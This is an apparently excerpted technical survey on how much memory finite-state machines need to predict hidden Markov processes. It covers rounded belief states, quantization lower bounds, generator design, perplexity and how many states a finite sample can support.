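After the first 1 the machine stores 0.737 where the exact belief is 0.740, and after a second 1 it stores 0.780 where the exact belief is 0.777. Feng and Meng started from the initial state and followed both symbols from every state they reached until no new ones appeared. They reached only 29 of the 72 states, so 5 bits are enough to label them.

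Their grid is finer than a model with two hidden states requires. The general proof allows for rounding errors in two log-odds coordinates. Each error can be up to half the grid spacing, so two errors in opposite directions can add a full spacing to the Hilbert distance. A model with two hidden states has only one such coordinate, so a spacing of 0.08 is enough for the same tolerance. This gives 37 states, and following the transitions in the same way shows that 21 of them are reachable.

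Feng and Meng prove that no machine can do this with fewer than six states. They use six pasts of five symbols each, 00000, 00010, 01110, 00001, 11101 and 01011, whose beliefs range from 0.218 to 0.770. For any two of these pasts, the probability that the next two symbols are 00, or the probability that they are 11, differs by a factor of more than e^0.2. One prediction cannot be within a factor of e^0.1 of both probabilities, so the six pasts need six different states. The smallest possible machine therefore has between 6 and 21 states.

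### How much memory a given accuracy takes

For stationary models with two hidden states and only positive probabilities, Feng and Meng show that rounding uses memory of the best possible order, log(1/ε) bits. The number of states K must grow at least as fast as some power of 1/ε, and the rounding machine needs at most a constant times 1/ε. The lower bound holds even for machines whose update rule changes with time. The exceptions are models whose symbols are independent, for which one state is exact.

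For the two-regime model their bounds give exponents of about 0.13 and 1, which leaves the number of bits uncertain by a factor of almost eight. An argument that they do not give settles the exponent at 0.54, the box-counting dimension dim₀. If two pasts of the same length share a state, the machine makes the same prediction of the next symbol for both, so the two beliefs can be at most about 2ε apart. The states must therefore cover the reachable beliefs with intervals of that width, and the number of intervals grows like (1/ε)^0.54. The number of states grows no faster than this, because every stored belief lies within about ε of a reachable one, and the number of grid points that close to the reachable beliefs grows at the same rate.

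Feng and Meng's own counts agree with this. Rounding to 4,590 equally spaced beliefs leaves 257 reachable states, and rounding to 458,825 leaves 3,139. The second grid is about 100 times finer and has 12.2 times as many reachable states, close to the 12.0 given by 100^0.54.

In this model, a recursive machine needs only a constant factor more states than a static grid of cells of comparable accuracy. Its predictive distortion d is of order ε², so K grows like (1/d)^0.27, the same power as for the cells. The entropy of its state also grows at the same rate as the entropy of the cell, so to leading order it matches the minimum set by the rate-distortion curve, even though the theorem behind that curve does not require features to be updatable.

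### Where the guarantee gets expensive or fails

The state count behind the guarantee is

K ≤ 1 + (1 + ⌈2L/((1 − κ)ε)⌉)^(m−1),

where m is the number of hidden states, L is the logarithm of the ratio of the largest to the smallest transition probability, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

Slower forgetting raises κ, which increases the number of states K. If the regime flips with probability r, then κ = 1 − 2r. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 72 states at r = 0.2 and about 4,600 at r = 0.01. The memory rises only from 7 to 13 bits because it grows with the logarithm of 1/r.

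More hidden states increase the exponent. With ten hidden states and the same L and κ, the grid has 71 points in each of nine coordinates, or about 5 × 10¹⁶ points, which take 56 bits. Nobody has shown in general that so many points are necessary. Feng and Meng's matching lower bound covers only two hidden states. With more, some differences between beliefs may not affect the probabilities of future symbols, and a machine does not need to store those differences.

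A transition probability of zero can make Δ infinite and κ equal to 1, and then the formula gives no bound. Suppose the regime in the running example never flips. Each 1 adds ln 9 to the log-odds and each 0 subtracts it, so the belief records how many more 1s than 0s have appeared. If two pasts of equal length contain different numbers of 1s, some common continuation brings the first belief to exactly 1/2 and leaves the second at least 2 ln 9 away in log-odds. The next symbol is then 0 with probability 1/2 in the first case, while in the second the rarer symbol has a probability of at most 0.11. By the consistency condition the two pasts cannot share a state, so the machine needs n + 1 states after n symbols, and no finite machine keeps the tolerance of 0.1.

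The error can stay bounded even when some transition probabilities are zero. The Even Process never stays in state B, so κ = 1, but a machine with four states is exact. Two of its states represent certainty that the process is in A or in B, and the machine alternates between the other two until the first 0 appears. More generally, if every emission probability is positive and, for some number k, every hidden state can reach every other in exactly k steps, then k updates together contract the Hilbert distance. The error is then bounded as before, with a larger constant.

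### Guarantees that hold on average

Rounding the belief after each step is older than these bounds. Boyen and Koller (2013), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, which first appeared in 1998, needed it for systems with many variables. Twenty binary variables have about a million joint values, and the exact belief assigns a probability to each. Boyen and Koller replace it with a product of separate beliefs about groups of variables that interact only weakly. When a symbol arrives, they update this product. The result is generally no longer a product, so they approximate it by a new one.

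To show that the errors remain bounded, they measure them by relative entropy, because conditioning on an observation can increase the Euclidean distance without limit. Their contraction rate γ is the smallest overlap between two rows of the transition matrix, called δ(T) in the bounds for fixed-prior windows. They prove that a transition multiplies the relative entropy between two beliefs by at most 1 − γ. The Bayes step does not increase it on average over the possible symbols. If each approximation adds at most η, the expected error never exceeds η/γ.

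In the two-regime model γ = 0.4, so the average relative entropy between the true belief and one that started from the wrong prior falls at least as fast as 0.6^t. McDonald and Yüksel's theorem could not establish this exponential rate for the model. Boyen and Koller's condition requires only that any two hidden states have a possible successor in common, which is easier to meet than requiring every transition probability to be positive. The Even Process meets this condition, with γ = 1/2. On two practical models, Boyen and Koller's product approximation made inference orders of magnitude faster with little loss of accuracy.

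In return, the guarantee is weaker, because it holds on average over observations and allows large errors after rare histories. It also covers only approximating a belief by a product, whose factors are still real numbers. A finite-state machine would have to round these factors too, without rounding the probability of any possible state to zero.

Le Gland and Oudjane (2004), in *Stability and uniform approximation of nonlinear filters using the Hilbert metric*, gave the contraction inequality in the form that Feng and Meng use. They applied it to particle filters, which represent the belief by random samples, and proved under a mixing assumption that several of these filters converge to the exact belief uniformly in time.

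When the hidden process mixes too little for such results, the observations can still make the belief forget its starting point. Van Handel (2009), in *Uniform Observability of Hidden Markov Models and Filter Stability for Unstable Signals*, calls a model observable if different initial distributions of the hidden state always lead to different distributions of the observations. Observability is enough for forgetting if the hidden state stays, with high probability, in a bounded region. Uniform observability, a stronger property, is enough even if the hidden state does not stay in such a region.

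Forgetting in this sense does not guarantee that a rounding machine works. The regime that never flips is observable, and the belief about it forgets any prior that gives both regimes positive probability, because every such prior leads to near certainty about the true regime. But the difference in log-odds between two beliefs never shrinks, and the worst-case guarantee fails for every finite machine. A finite machine can still do well on average. A counter of 1s minus 0s, capped at ±k, predicts badly only when the recent symbols have been very misleading, and its excess log loss falls exponentially with k.

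Other results hold on average rather than in the worst case. *Stability and Uniform Particle Approximation of Nonlinear Filters* proves that filters for some non-ergodic hidden processes forget their initial belief, on average over the observations, and that a special particle filter stays close to the exact belief, also on average. Kim argues that guarantees for every history are generally unavailable once a controller acts on the system, and that they would require accuracy on exponentially rare paths. Kim's bounds for long windows therefore assume only that beliefs converge on average.

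### Putting the hidden state on a grid

In 2005, Gilles Pagès and Huyên Pham proposed a different kind of rounding for hidden states with continuous values, such as prices or positions. The belief is then a distribution over infinitely many values, so it has no finite list of probabilities to round. Their method, as described in *An application to credit risk of a hybrid Monte Carlo-Optimal quantization method* (2009), rounds the hidden state itself to a finite grid at each time step and approximates the belief by probabilities on the grid points.

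The grids minimise the average distance between the hidden state and its nearest grid point, so they are denser where the state is more likely to be. According to *Improved error bounds for quantization based numerical schemes* (2015), the error of the resulting forecasts is at most a constant times the sum of the grid errors over all steps so far. The constant depends on the number of steps, so the bound can grow as the filter runs, unlike the bound η/(1 − κ) for rounded log-odds. The grids also solve a different problem from rounding. They turn a continuous model into one with finitely many hidden states, but the probabilities on the grid points can still take infinitely many values.

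Later work also put the belief on a grid. *Partially observed optimal stopping problem for discrete-time Markov processes* (2016) builds on a method for deciding when to stop a process whose state is only partly visible. That method approximates the belief and the observations together on a series of grids. It works especially well if the hidden state has few possible values, because the belief then has few dimensions. The number of dimensions is also why Feng and Meng's state count has m − 1 in its exponent.

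### A count that is easy to state and expensive to keep

The two-regime machine works because each update shrinks the old errors. Feng and Meng also study a process for which old errors do not shrink for n steps. It begins with n fair coin flips. Every later bit copies the bit n steps earlier, and the copy is wrong with probability (1 − δ)/2, where δ is positive and at most 1/2. Any n consecutive bits look like independent fair coin flips, but the next n bits are noisy copies of them.

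In this process, the last n bits determine the distribution over futures, and different n-bit windows lead to different distributions, so there are 2^n equally likely causal states and the statistical complexity is finite, at n bits. Knowing the state improves prediction very little. For n = 512 and δ = 0.02, the excess entropy is about 0.15 bits, and a predictor that always gives both symbols a probability of 1/2 loses only 0.0003 bits per symbol.

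Longer forecasts depend much more on the past. If S of the last n bits are 1s, the probability that the next n bits are all 1s is

((1 + δ)/2)^S · ((1 − δ)/2)^(n−S).

The logarithm of this probability is a linear function of S, so a machine that has to report the probability must keep track of S. At δ = 0.02, an error of one in the count changes the log probability by 0.04 nats.

Storing S takes about log₂ n bits, but a machine that stores only S cannot update it, because it does not know which bit is leaving the window. With n = 4, the windows 1000 and 0001 both have a count of 1. If a 0 arrives, they become 0000 and 0010, with counts of 0 and 1. To keep an exact count, the machine needs a separate state for each of the 2^n windows. Any two windows have a last position where they differ. Once enough 0s have arrived to push out everything before that position, the two counts differ by one,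 so the windows cannot share a state.

Approximate counts need less memory. Let s be the allowed root-mean-square error. Feng and Meng prove that the smallest sufficient memory is of order

n/(1 + s²) + log₂ n bits,

as long as s² is at most some fixed fraction of n below n/4. At s² = n/4 no memory is necessary, because n/2 is then always an acceptable estimate.

The first term comes from using the machine's later estimates to recover the number of 1s in each part of the window. If the window is divided into blocks of L bits, then while one block leaves, the count changes by the number of 1s that enter minus the number that leave. Anyone who knows the machine's current state and the next n bits can therefore run the machine forward, subtract its estimate before a block leaves from its estimate after, and solve for the number of 1s in that block. The mean squared error of this number is at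 most 4s².

The new bits alone would not reveal the number so precisely, because they are noisy copies of the old ones. Each block's count has variance L/4, and at least three quarters of that variance remains once the new bits are known. When L is a large enough multiple of 1 + s², the recorded state must therefore contain at least one bit of information about each block. Given the new bits, the blocks are independent, so the information about them adds up to at least n/L bits. This argument depends on the noise, because if every copy were perfect, the count would never change, and a machine could count the first n bits and then stop, using n + 1 states.

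The log₂ n term arises before any bit has left. Feng and Meng obtain it using a theorem of Braverman, Garg and Woodruff, which implies that even a rough running count of n fair coin flips takes memory of order log n.

A queue of block counts achieves the same order. The machine divides the stream into blocks of about s² bits and stores, for each block, how far its count is from the average, in units of about s. Typical deviations are around one unit, so short codes are enough, and the n/s² blocks together take order n/s² bits. If an unusual stretch overflows the queue, the machine clears it and reports n/2 until the queue has filled again. This happens so rarely that it hardly affects the average error.

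These bounds describe large windows and are of little use for moderate ones. For n = 512, δ = 0.02 and a tolerance of 0.1 nats on the log probability, s is about 2.5. The general lower bound is then zero bits, and the queue in the proof has a capacity of 1,143 bits, more than an exact record of the window would take. A simpler machine needs only 47 bits, provided that an external clock marks the block boundaries. It stores the number of 1s in each of the last six complete blocks of 99 bits and in the current partial block. When the oldest block has partly left the window, the machine assumes that the 1s in that block are spread evenly, which is the only source of error. Three bits would be enough to write down the current number of 1s in the window with the same accuracy.

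If every history must meet the tolerance, the machine needs still more memory, of order n/(1 + s), where s is now the largest error allowed. In the example with 512 bits, it needs at least 102 bits, and 174 are enough.

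## The least loss possible with K states, for one step and for long forecasts

The constructions so far show what loss a machine of a given size can achieve, but another machine of the same size might do better. A lower bound on the loss of every machine with K states limits the possible improvement.

Counting a machine's possible forecasts gives a lower bound on its loss. A recursive machine forecasts the next symbol from its current state alone, so a machine with K states has at most K different next-symbol forecasts at any given time. In the two-regime model, the true probability that the next symbol is 1 takes infinitely many values between 0.26 and 0.74. The machine must approximate them all with at most K numbers, so its error is at least that of the best choice of K numbers.

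### Replacing every forecast by one of K

Let V be the true distribution of the next symbol given the infinite past, and let μ be the long-run distribution of V. A machine in state z forecasts q_z, and its excess log loss per symbol is the average relative entropy between V and q_z. Feng and Meng turn this into a squared distance with Pinsker's inequality:

relative entropy of V from q ≥ 2 · TV(V, q)² nats.

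TV is the total variation distance, half the summed absolute difference between the two distributions, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The bounds for fixed-prior windows used the full sum. With a binary alphabet, TV is the absolute difference between the two probabilities of a 1.

The distance from V to q_z is at least the distance from V to the nearest of the machine's K forecasts. The best possible choice of K forecasts leaves the quantization error

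D_K = min over c₁, …, c_K of the average of min_j TV(V, c_j)²,

and therefore

excess log loss ≥ 2 D_K nats per symbol.

In the two-regime model, D_K is the mean squared error that remains after rounding the probability of a 1 to the nearest of K well-chosen values. With K = 1 the best value is 1/2, and D₁ is the variance of V, about 0.039. This gives a lower bound on the loss of 0.113 bits per symbol, and the predictor that ignores the past has a loss of 0.117. With K = 2 the best values are 0.308 and 0.692, the forecasts after a 0 and after a 1. D₂ is about 0.0022, so the bound is 0.0065 bits per symbol. The machine that stores the last symbol has a loss of 0.0074, so no other two-state machine can improve on it by more than 0.001 bits per symbol.

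The bound holds for any stationary process and for machines whose forecasts change with time. It also covers processes with infinite excess entropy, which no finite hidden Markov model can generate. Marzen and Crutchfield suggest using a one-step loss for these processes, because distortion over the whole future needs a more careful definition for them.

### Merging causal states

Feng and Meng build on a one-step argument from *Provable superior accuracy in machine learned quantum models* (Yang, Garner and colleagues, 2021). Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether a quantum memory can outperform every classical memory of the same size, so they needed a lower bound on the loss of classical memories. For a process with finitely many causal states, they try every way of merging those states into K groups, find the best forecast for each group, and take the smallest resulting loss. Splitting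 a causal state between groups never helps, because all its pasts lead to the same distribution over futures.

One test process is a renewal process that emits 1s separated by zero, one or two 0s, with equal probability. The causal state is the number of 0s since the last 1, and the next symbol is 1 with probability 1/3, 1/2 or 1. For a machine with two states, merging the counts 0 and 1 loses the least, 0.0115 nats per symbol. However, no such machine can maintain this grouping. When a 0 arrives, a count of 0 becomes 1 and stays in the group, while a count of 1 becomes 2 and leaves it, and the machine's state does not record which count it had. With two states and two symbols there are only 16 fixed update rules. The best of them stores the last symbol and loses 0.087 nats per symbol.

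Yang and colleagues narrow this gap by scoring the forecast of several symbols at once. They score as many symbols as the number of recent symbols needed to determine the causal state, which is two for this process. A group that predicts the next symbol well but the next two badly then loses its advantage, and the bound rises to 0.044 nats per symbol. For a Markov chain, the last symbol determines the causal state, so a machine can maintain any grouping and the bound is exact.

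The counting argument doesn't apply to a quantum memory, because a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in a continuum of states, and each state can have its own forecast. Yang and colleagues ran a one-qubit model of the renewal process on an IBM quantum computer, and its loss was 2.12 standard deviations below their classical bound. *Dimension reduction in quantum sampling of stochastic processes* (2024) also computes lower bounds for classical models with truncated memory. It does this for a process based on a chain of interacting spins, where quantum models also do much better.

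### How fast the bound falls as K grows

The rate at which D_K falls defines the quantization dimension of μ, written dim_Q here:

D_K ∼ K^(−2/dim_Q).

If V is spread evenly over an interval, K equally spaced values leave a squared error of order 1/K², so dim_Q is 1. For a fractal distribution, the K values can concentrate where V falls, so the error shrinks faster and dim_Q is smaller. Feng and Meng note that the quantization dimension can differ from both the box-counting and the information dimension, even for simple self-similar fractals.

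In the two-regime model, the quantization dimension dim_Q is about 0.50 when computed numerically, between the information dimension of 0.36 and the box-counting dimension of 0.54. For fractals with separate pieces, like this one, dim_Q is the number s for which the sum of (P(w) ℓ(w)²)^(s/(2+s)) over all words w of length L neither grows nor shrinks as L increases. Here P(w) is the probability of w, and ℓ(w) is the length of the interval of beliefs that remains after w.

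A summary that loses d nats about the whole future loses at most d about the next symbol, so the bound also applies to the predictive distortion. The number of states must grow at least as fast as (1/d)^(dim_Q/2), or (1/d)^0.25 here. By the quadratic bound for belief cells, growth as (1/d)^0.27 is enough. Marzen and Crutchfield's original exponent, the full box-counting dimension of 0.54, is about twice as large as necessary for this model.

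The upper and lower bounds match less well for other models. If some reachable beliefs assign a hidden state a probability close to zero, the general upper bound for cells has exponent dim₀ and the lower bound has exponent dim_Q/2, so the exponents differ by a factor of at least two. Pinsker's inequality also loses a constant factor. It understates a small relative entropy by less than a quarter in the two-regime model, but by an arbitrarily large factor as true probabilities approach 0 or 1.

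Feng and Meng's proven exponent for the two-regime model is much smaller, about 0.065. They do not calculate dim_Q. Instead, they show that V cannot concentrate too strongly in any one place: an interval of width r has probability at most C r^δ for some constant C. If the K forecasts each cover a radius r so small that together they capture at most half the probability, then V is at least r away from all of them half of the time. This gives

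D_K ≥ ½ (2CK)^(−2/δ).

For the two-regime model, δ is 0.13 because each additional symbol has probability at most 0.74 and shrinks the gaps between intervals of belief by at most a factor of about ten. Both limits are reached during long runs of identical symbols, where the beliefs are most crowded. The exponent δ/2 = 0.065 therefore describes the most crowded spot, while dim_Q reflects the whole distribution.

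This argument works for every two-state model with positive probabilities whose symbols are not independent, even if the update maps send beliefs to overlapping ranges. In such a model, a long enough run of one symbol and an equally long run of another send beliefs to separate ranges. A narrow enough target interval can therefore meet only one of these ranges, which excludes a fixed share of the possible pasts. Repeating this step further back in time gives the power of r.

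### A recursive machine that reaches the bound

The quantization bound does not account for how a machine updates its state, so a recursive machine may be unable to reach it, as the renewal process showed. For the two-regime model, a recursive machine can reach the right exponent, though Feng and Meng do not give the argument for this.

The machine uses windows of variable length. Its state is the word w obtained by reading the past backwards from the latest symbol and stopping as soon as P(w) ℓ(w)² falls below a small threshold θ. This rule extends common words that leave a wide interval of beliefs, but not words that are rare or that already narrow the belief to a small interval.

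The machine can update its state from the current stopping word w and the new symbol y. The word wy is less probable than w and its interval is shorter, so P(wy) ℓ(wy)² is also below θ. The stopping word for the new past is therefore wy or a shorter ending of it, and the machine never needs a symbol it has already dropped. At the start, when there are too few symbols to reach a stopping word, the machine needs extra states, which at most double K.

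Each state contributes at most a constant times θ to the average loss, because the relative entropy within an interval is of order ℓ(w)². The best K forecasts spread their error among intervals in the same way, so the loss of this machine also falls like K^(−2/dim_Q). The least excess log loss with K states is therefore of order K^(−4), with dim_Q rounded to 0.50.

### The loss adds up in a long forecast

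A machine can also generate the future by sampling a symbol from its forecast, updating its state as if it had observed that symbol, and repeating. Such a generator is unifilar, meaning its output determines its states.

One way to judge the generator is the relative entropy between the true distribution of the next T symbols and the distribution that it produces, averaged over pasts. By the chain rule, this total is the sum of T one-step losses. Each one compares the true next-symbol distribution with the generator's, given the same preceding symbols. Those symbols determine the generator's state, so its distribution is one of at most K at every step, and the one-step bound applies T times:

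total relative entropy ≥ 2 T D_K nats.

This bound holds for a machine that has to forecast well at every time, however much of the past it has seen. For a single forecast made before any symbol arrives, Feng and Meng prove the same bound minus a constant (6.9 nats in the two-regime model).

The rounding machine of the previous section keeps its belief accurate forever, because the update maps shrink old errors. But each step also loses a little probability, and later steps do not recover it. Feng and Meng illustrate this with a machine that rounds the belief to 17 equally spaced values. After a long run of 1s the true belief is close to 0.782, but the machine is stuck at 0.7625, because the update moves it to 0.780 and rounding moves it back. It gives the next 1 a probability of 0.71 instead of 0.726. The log-ratio error is 0.022 nats per symbol and reaches 356 nats after 16,384 consecutive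 1s.

Adding grid points at the two beliefs that long runs lead to reduces that error to 0.02 nats. This works for runs, but it cannot stop the average loss from growing, because the bound applies to every set of K forecasts. In Feng and Meng's simulations, the total relative entropy grew linearly with T for every grid they tried.

### Capping the total error

Suppose the total relative entropy must stay below ε. If ε = 0.1 nats, someone who knows the past and sees the next T symbols, which are equally likely to have come from the process or the machine, will guess the source correctly at most 61% of the time, whatever T is.

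If the total loss over T steps may be at most ε, each step may lose only ε/T. Feng and Meng prove that a unifilar generator then needs memory of order log(T/ε) bits for every positive two-state model whose symbols are not independent. For the upper bound, they round the belief to a precision of order √(ε/T), which is enough because the relative entropy of one step is quadratic in the rounding error. They prove the same order of memory for a stricter criterion, in which the generator's probability for every word of up to T symbols must be within a factor e^ε of the true one. This requires a precision of order ε/T because log-ratio errors can add up linearly along a word.

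The table gives the numbers for the two-regime model at ε = 0.1. The last column includes smaller machines that Feng and Meng do not consider.

| Task | Horizon T | Proven minimum of states | Feng and Meng's machine | Smallest machine known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about future events | any | 6 | 29 | 21 |
| Generate, total relative entropy at most ε | 100 | 4 | 51 | 4 |
| Generate, total relative entropy at most ε | 10,000 | 11 | 183 | 16 |
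| Generate, every word within a factor e^ε | 100 | 6 | 257 | 257 |
| Generate, every word within a factor e^ε | 10,000 | 11 | 3,139 | 3,139 |

The general formula with exponent 0.065 gives less than one state for these horizons, so Feng and Meng calculate the minimum directly. They list all 65,536 pasts of length 16, find the best K forecasts for them in exact arithmetic, and bound the error from ignoring older symbols. With three forecasts, D₃ is above 0.00122, so the loss over 100 symbols is at least 0.24 nats, and the machine needs a fourth state. With ten forecasts, D₁₀ is above 0.0000062, so the loss over 10,000 symbols is at least 0.12 nats.

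For the total relative entropy, ordinary windows come close to these limits. The machine that stores the last two symbols has four states and loses 0.0005 nats per symbol, or about 0.05 nats over 100 symbols. It also needs a starting state, and starting as if the last two symbols had been 01 raises the total to about 0.09, still below 0.1. Four states are therefore necessary and sufficient at T = 100. A window of four symbols, with 16 states, loses about 0.03 nats over 10,000 symbols, plus a similar loss from the choice of starting state.

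Feng and Meng's machines are larger because they keep the relative entropy below a bound after every possible history, whereas the criterion uses only its average over histories.

For the variable-length windows, setting T · K^(−2/dim_Q) equal to ε gives a minimum K of order (T/ε)^(dim_Q/2), which is (T/ε)^0.25. Doubling the horizon therefore adds about a quarter of a bit of memory. Feng and Meng's results only place the exponent between 0.065 and 0.5. For the stricter criterion, their proven range is 0.065 to 1, and the dimensions narrow it to between 0.25 and 0.54.

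The loss in bits is small, but no finite unifilar generator can keep the total loss within a fixed limit at every horizon. Feng and Meng prove this for any stationary process whose next-symbol distribution takes infinitely many values.

### Simulating a private hidden regime

The two-regime model generates its process exactly and indefinitely with two hidden states. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the model is not unifilar and its output does not reveal its regime.

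Feng and Meng use this to remove the horizon cost. Their private-state generator observes the past with the rounding machine. When someone asks for a forecast, it does the following:

1. Draw a regime at random, using the stored belief z as the probability.
2. Emit a symbol with the probabilities of that regime.
3. Let the regime flip with probability 1/5, and return to step 2.

The generator uses its approximate belief z only in the first step, then runs the exact model. The probability that it produces a word is the average of the word's probabilities under the two regimes, weighted by z. As with event queries, this is within a factor e^ε of the true probability if z is within ε of the true belief in Hilbert distance, however long the word is.

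The generator has only two private states, but it is not limited to two forecasts. The chain rule compares forecasts given the preceding symbols, and here those symbols do not determine which private state the generator is in. Its next-symbol distribution given those symbols is therefore an average over the states it could be in. This average, which the generator does not store, changes with every new symbol and can take infinitely many values.

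For the two-regime model at ε = 0.1, the generator has 29 states for observing and 2 for simulating. These 31 states fit in five bits and work for every horizon. More generally, Feng and Meng prove that for positive two-state models whose symbols are not independent, private-state generators need memory of order log(1/ε) bits, whatever the horizon T. The memory must depend on ε because the observer's state alone determines the distribution of the first simulated symbol, so the one-step counting argument still applies to that symbol.

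If only the average total matters, an even simpler generator is enough. Let it ignore the past completely and start each simulation with a fair coin flip between the regimes. The relative entropy between the true future and this simulation, averaged over pasts, is the excess entropy of 0.125 bits, or 0.087 nats, which is below the budget of 0.1 nats at every horizon. A unifilar generator needs at least 11 states to meet the same budget over 10,000 symbols. (The coin flip fails the stricter criterion, because its worst-case error is at least 0.75 nats.)

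Feng and Meng's simulations compare the two kinds of generator when both start from the same rounded beliefs. Over 4,096 symbols with 17 grid points, the estimated total relative entropy was 1.71 nats for the unifilar machine and 0.0005 for the private-state generator. With 257 grid points, the totals were 0.0036 and 0.000001.

A program can also implement the private regime as extra output. At each step it writes the next regime along with the visible symbol, and a filter deletes the regime before anyone sees the text. The state is a function of the full output, including the deleted part. Storing all the past regimes would count as memory, but the program needs only the latest one.

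### Why perplexity hides the cost of the horizon

The other way to avoid the horizon cost is to allow a fixed error per symbol. This is the usual practice for language models, which people compare by perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss. For a forecast of T symbols, the expected average is

average log loss = [H(Y₁…Y_T) + total relative entropy] / T.

The machine affects only the second term, and the formula divides that term by T. If the total stays at ε, its contribution ε/T approaches zero as T grows. If the machine loses a fixed amount a per symbol, the total is aT, but the average, and so the perplexity, reflects only a.

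The four-state window machine for the two-regime model loses 0.0005 nats per symbol. This raises the perplexity from 1.845 to 1.846, whether the forecast has a hundred symbols or a million. The total loss is about 0.05 nats over 100 symbols and about 4.8 nats over 10,000. A typical sequence of 10,000 symbols is more than a hundred times less probable under the machine than under the process, so someone who knows both distributions can usually tell their outputs apart.

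With a loss of a nats per symbol as the target, the bound becomes a ≥ 2 D_K, and T drops out. Feng and Meng show that memory of order log(1/a) bits is then necessary and sufficient for the two-state models, at every horizon. Whether the horizon costs memory therefore depends on what the forecast is for. A fixed loss per symbol is a sensible target for ranking predictors, but a user who needs a whole generated sequence to be statistically faithful has to cap the total. (The same inequality applies to a language model that continues a prompt, provided that its output determines its state.)

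### Beyond two hidden states

The upper bounds hold for any number m of hidden states if all transition probabilities are positive. For the total relative entropy, they show that about ((m − 1)/2) log₂(T/ε) bits of memory are enough. Feng and Meng prove matching lower bounds only for m = 2.

One obstacle is that different beliefs can give the same next-symbol forecast. With a binary alphabet, V is a single number, so its quantization dimension is at most 1 even if the belief has nine coordinates. The lower bound is then at most ½ log₂(T/ε) bits, while the construction uses 4.5 log₂(T/ε) bits.

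Different beliefs about the hidden state can give the same forecast for the next symbol. Forecasting blocks of symbols, as in the method of Yang and colleagues, helps with this problem. A machine with K states has at most K forecasts for the next J symbols, just as it has at most K for the next one, so the same argument applies to blocks. If J is large enough that different beliefs give different block forecasts, the lower bound depends on the quantization dimension of the beliefs themselves. There is still no general proof that beliefs over more than two hidden states do not concentrate too strongly. In some models, such as the Simple Nonunifilar Source, there are countably many beliefs and a few of them have nearly all the probability, so a machine with few states can forecast well.

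Feng and Meng also leave open when a recursive machine can reach the quantization bound. Markov chains reach it exactly, and for the two-regime model the loss scales with the same power of K as the bound. For the renewal process with two states, the best fixed update rule loses about twice as much as the bound that scores two symbols at once. No general criterion separates these cases. The delayed-copy process suggests that the gap can be large, because updating a count in that process takes far more memory than storing it.

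All these bounds assume that the machine updates its state deterministically while it observes. It could instead update at random, for example by moving to a neighbouring grid point with a probability that depends on how close the belief is to that point. Randomized updates are known to save memory in the related problem of deciding between two hypotheses with a finite memory. In private simulation, randomness can replace memory while a machine generates, but nobody has established whether it also helps while the machine observes, when the loss is measured on the forecast averaged over the machine's random choices.

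## How many states a finite sample can support

The limits so far come only from memory, because we have assumed that the observer knows the process exactly. An observer who has to learn the process from N recorded symbols faces a second limit. With a short record, the observer cannot tell whether two similar pasts really lead to different forecasts, so the data support only a limited number of states, however much memory is available.

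Marzen and Crutchfield turn this into a rule. N symbols provide about N separate measurements of the predictive distortion d, so an estimate of d has an error of order 1/√N. A model whose distortion lies below that level makes distinctions that the data cannot confirm. Putting d = 1/√N into the trade-offs for windows and belief cells gives

K ≲ N^(½ · min(h₀/λ, dim₀)),

where h₀/λ is the exponent for windows and dim₀ the one for cells. The same substitution makes the coding cost grow at most like ½ · min(h/λ, dim₁) · log N. (They omit the factor ½ there, which leaves a valid but looser bound.)

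In the two-regime model, the window exponent of 0.28 is the smaller one, so the rule allows about N^0.14 states. Doubling the number of states takes about 140 times as much data.

### Comparing predictors on the same symbols

An error of order 1/√N applies when estimating the loss of one predictor on its own. In the two-regime model, the log loss on a single symbol has a standard deviation of about 0.55 bits, so the average over 10,000 symbols has a standard error of about 0.0055 bits. Remembering a second symbol lowers the average loss by only 0.0067 bits, which is hard to distinguish from that noise.

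But a modeller can run both predictors on the same 10,000 symbols and average the difference in their log losses. Most of the noise then cancels, because both predictors assign low probability to the same symbols. The standard deviation of the average difference is about 0.0014 bits, so the gain of 0.0067 bits is easy to detect. In general, if two predictors differ by a small relative entropy of D nats per symbol, their log losses differ by D on average, with a variance of about 2D. Over N symbols the difference becomes detectable once D is of order 1/N, which is far below 1/√N.

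A finite sample limits the number of states because the modeller has to estimate each state's forecast from the symbols that followed that state. For a sample of N symbols, Jorma Rissanen's description-length rule adds ½ log₂ N bits to the description for each estimated probability. Under this rule, extending the window in the two-regime model to two symbols shortens the total description only after about 1,600 symbols of data. Extending it to three takes about 50,000, and to four more than a million. Each doubling of the number of states K takes roughly 30 times as much data, so K grows like N^0.2.

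The lower bounds on loss lead to the same exponent. The least excess loss with K states is of order K^(−4), and estimating K forecasts adds a loss of order K/N, apart from a logarithmic factor. These two losses are of similar size when K is about N^(1/5). A standard criterion can therefore select more states than Marzen and Crutchfield's rule gives, but the rule's main conclusion still holds. The number of states grows as a small power of N, and the geometry of the beliefs determines that power.

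### The test on the Simple Nonunifilar Source

For the Simple Nonunifilar Source, whose belief states depend only on the number of 0s since the last 1, the distortion falls exponentially with the number of states, so the rule predicts that K grows like log N.

Marzen and Crutchfield tested this with Bayesian structural inference, which calculates the probability of each model in a list of candidate unifilar models, given the data. They generated sequences of up to 10,000 symbols from the source with p = q = 1/2. The prior probability of a model with K states was proportional to e^(−βK), with β set to 1, 4 or 8. For each sequence length, they averaged the number of states over all candidate models, weighting each model by its probability given the data.

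The candidates were all eventually Poisson renewal models. In a renewal process, the gaps between successive 1s are independent draws from one distribution. The process is eventually Poisson if the chance of a 1 stops changing after enough 0s. The true source is also a renewal process, but its chance of a 1 after n zeros is n/(2n + 2), which keeps rising towards 1/2 without reaching it, so no finite candidate is exact and longer sequences keep favouring larger models.

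The mean size grew in proportion to log N. Regressing its logarithm on log log N gave a slope of about 1, as predicted. A larger β gave smaller models. At β = 8, each additional state lowers a model's prior probability by a factor of about 3,000, so the sizes themselves depend heavily on the prior.

The experiment does not test the threshold of 1/√N, because if the distortion falls exponentially with K, a threshold of 1/N also gives a logarithm, with twice the constant. It is also hard to distinguish a logarithm from a small power using sequences of this length. Between N = 10 and N = 10,000, log N and N^0.2 both grow about fourfold, and the same regression applied to N^0.2 at each power of ten gives a slope of 0.97. The argument that the loss falls exponentially is better evidence for the logarithm than the simulation is.

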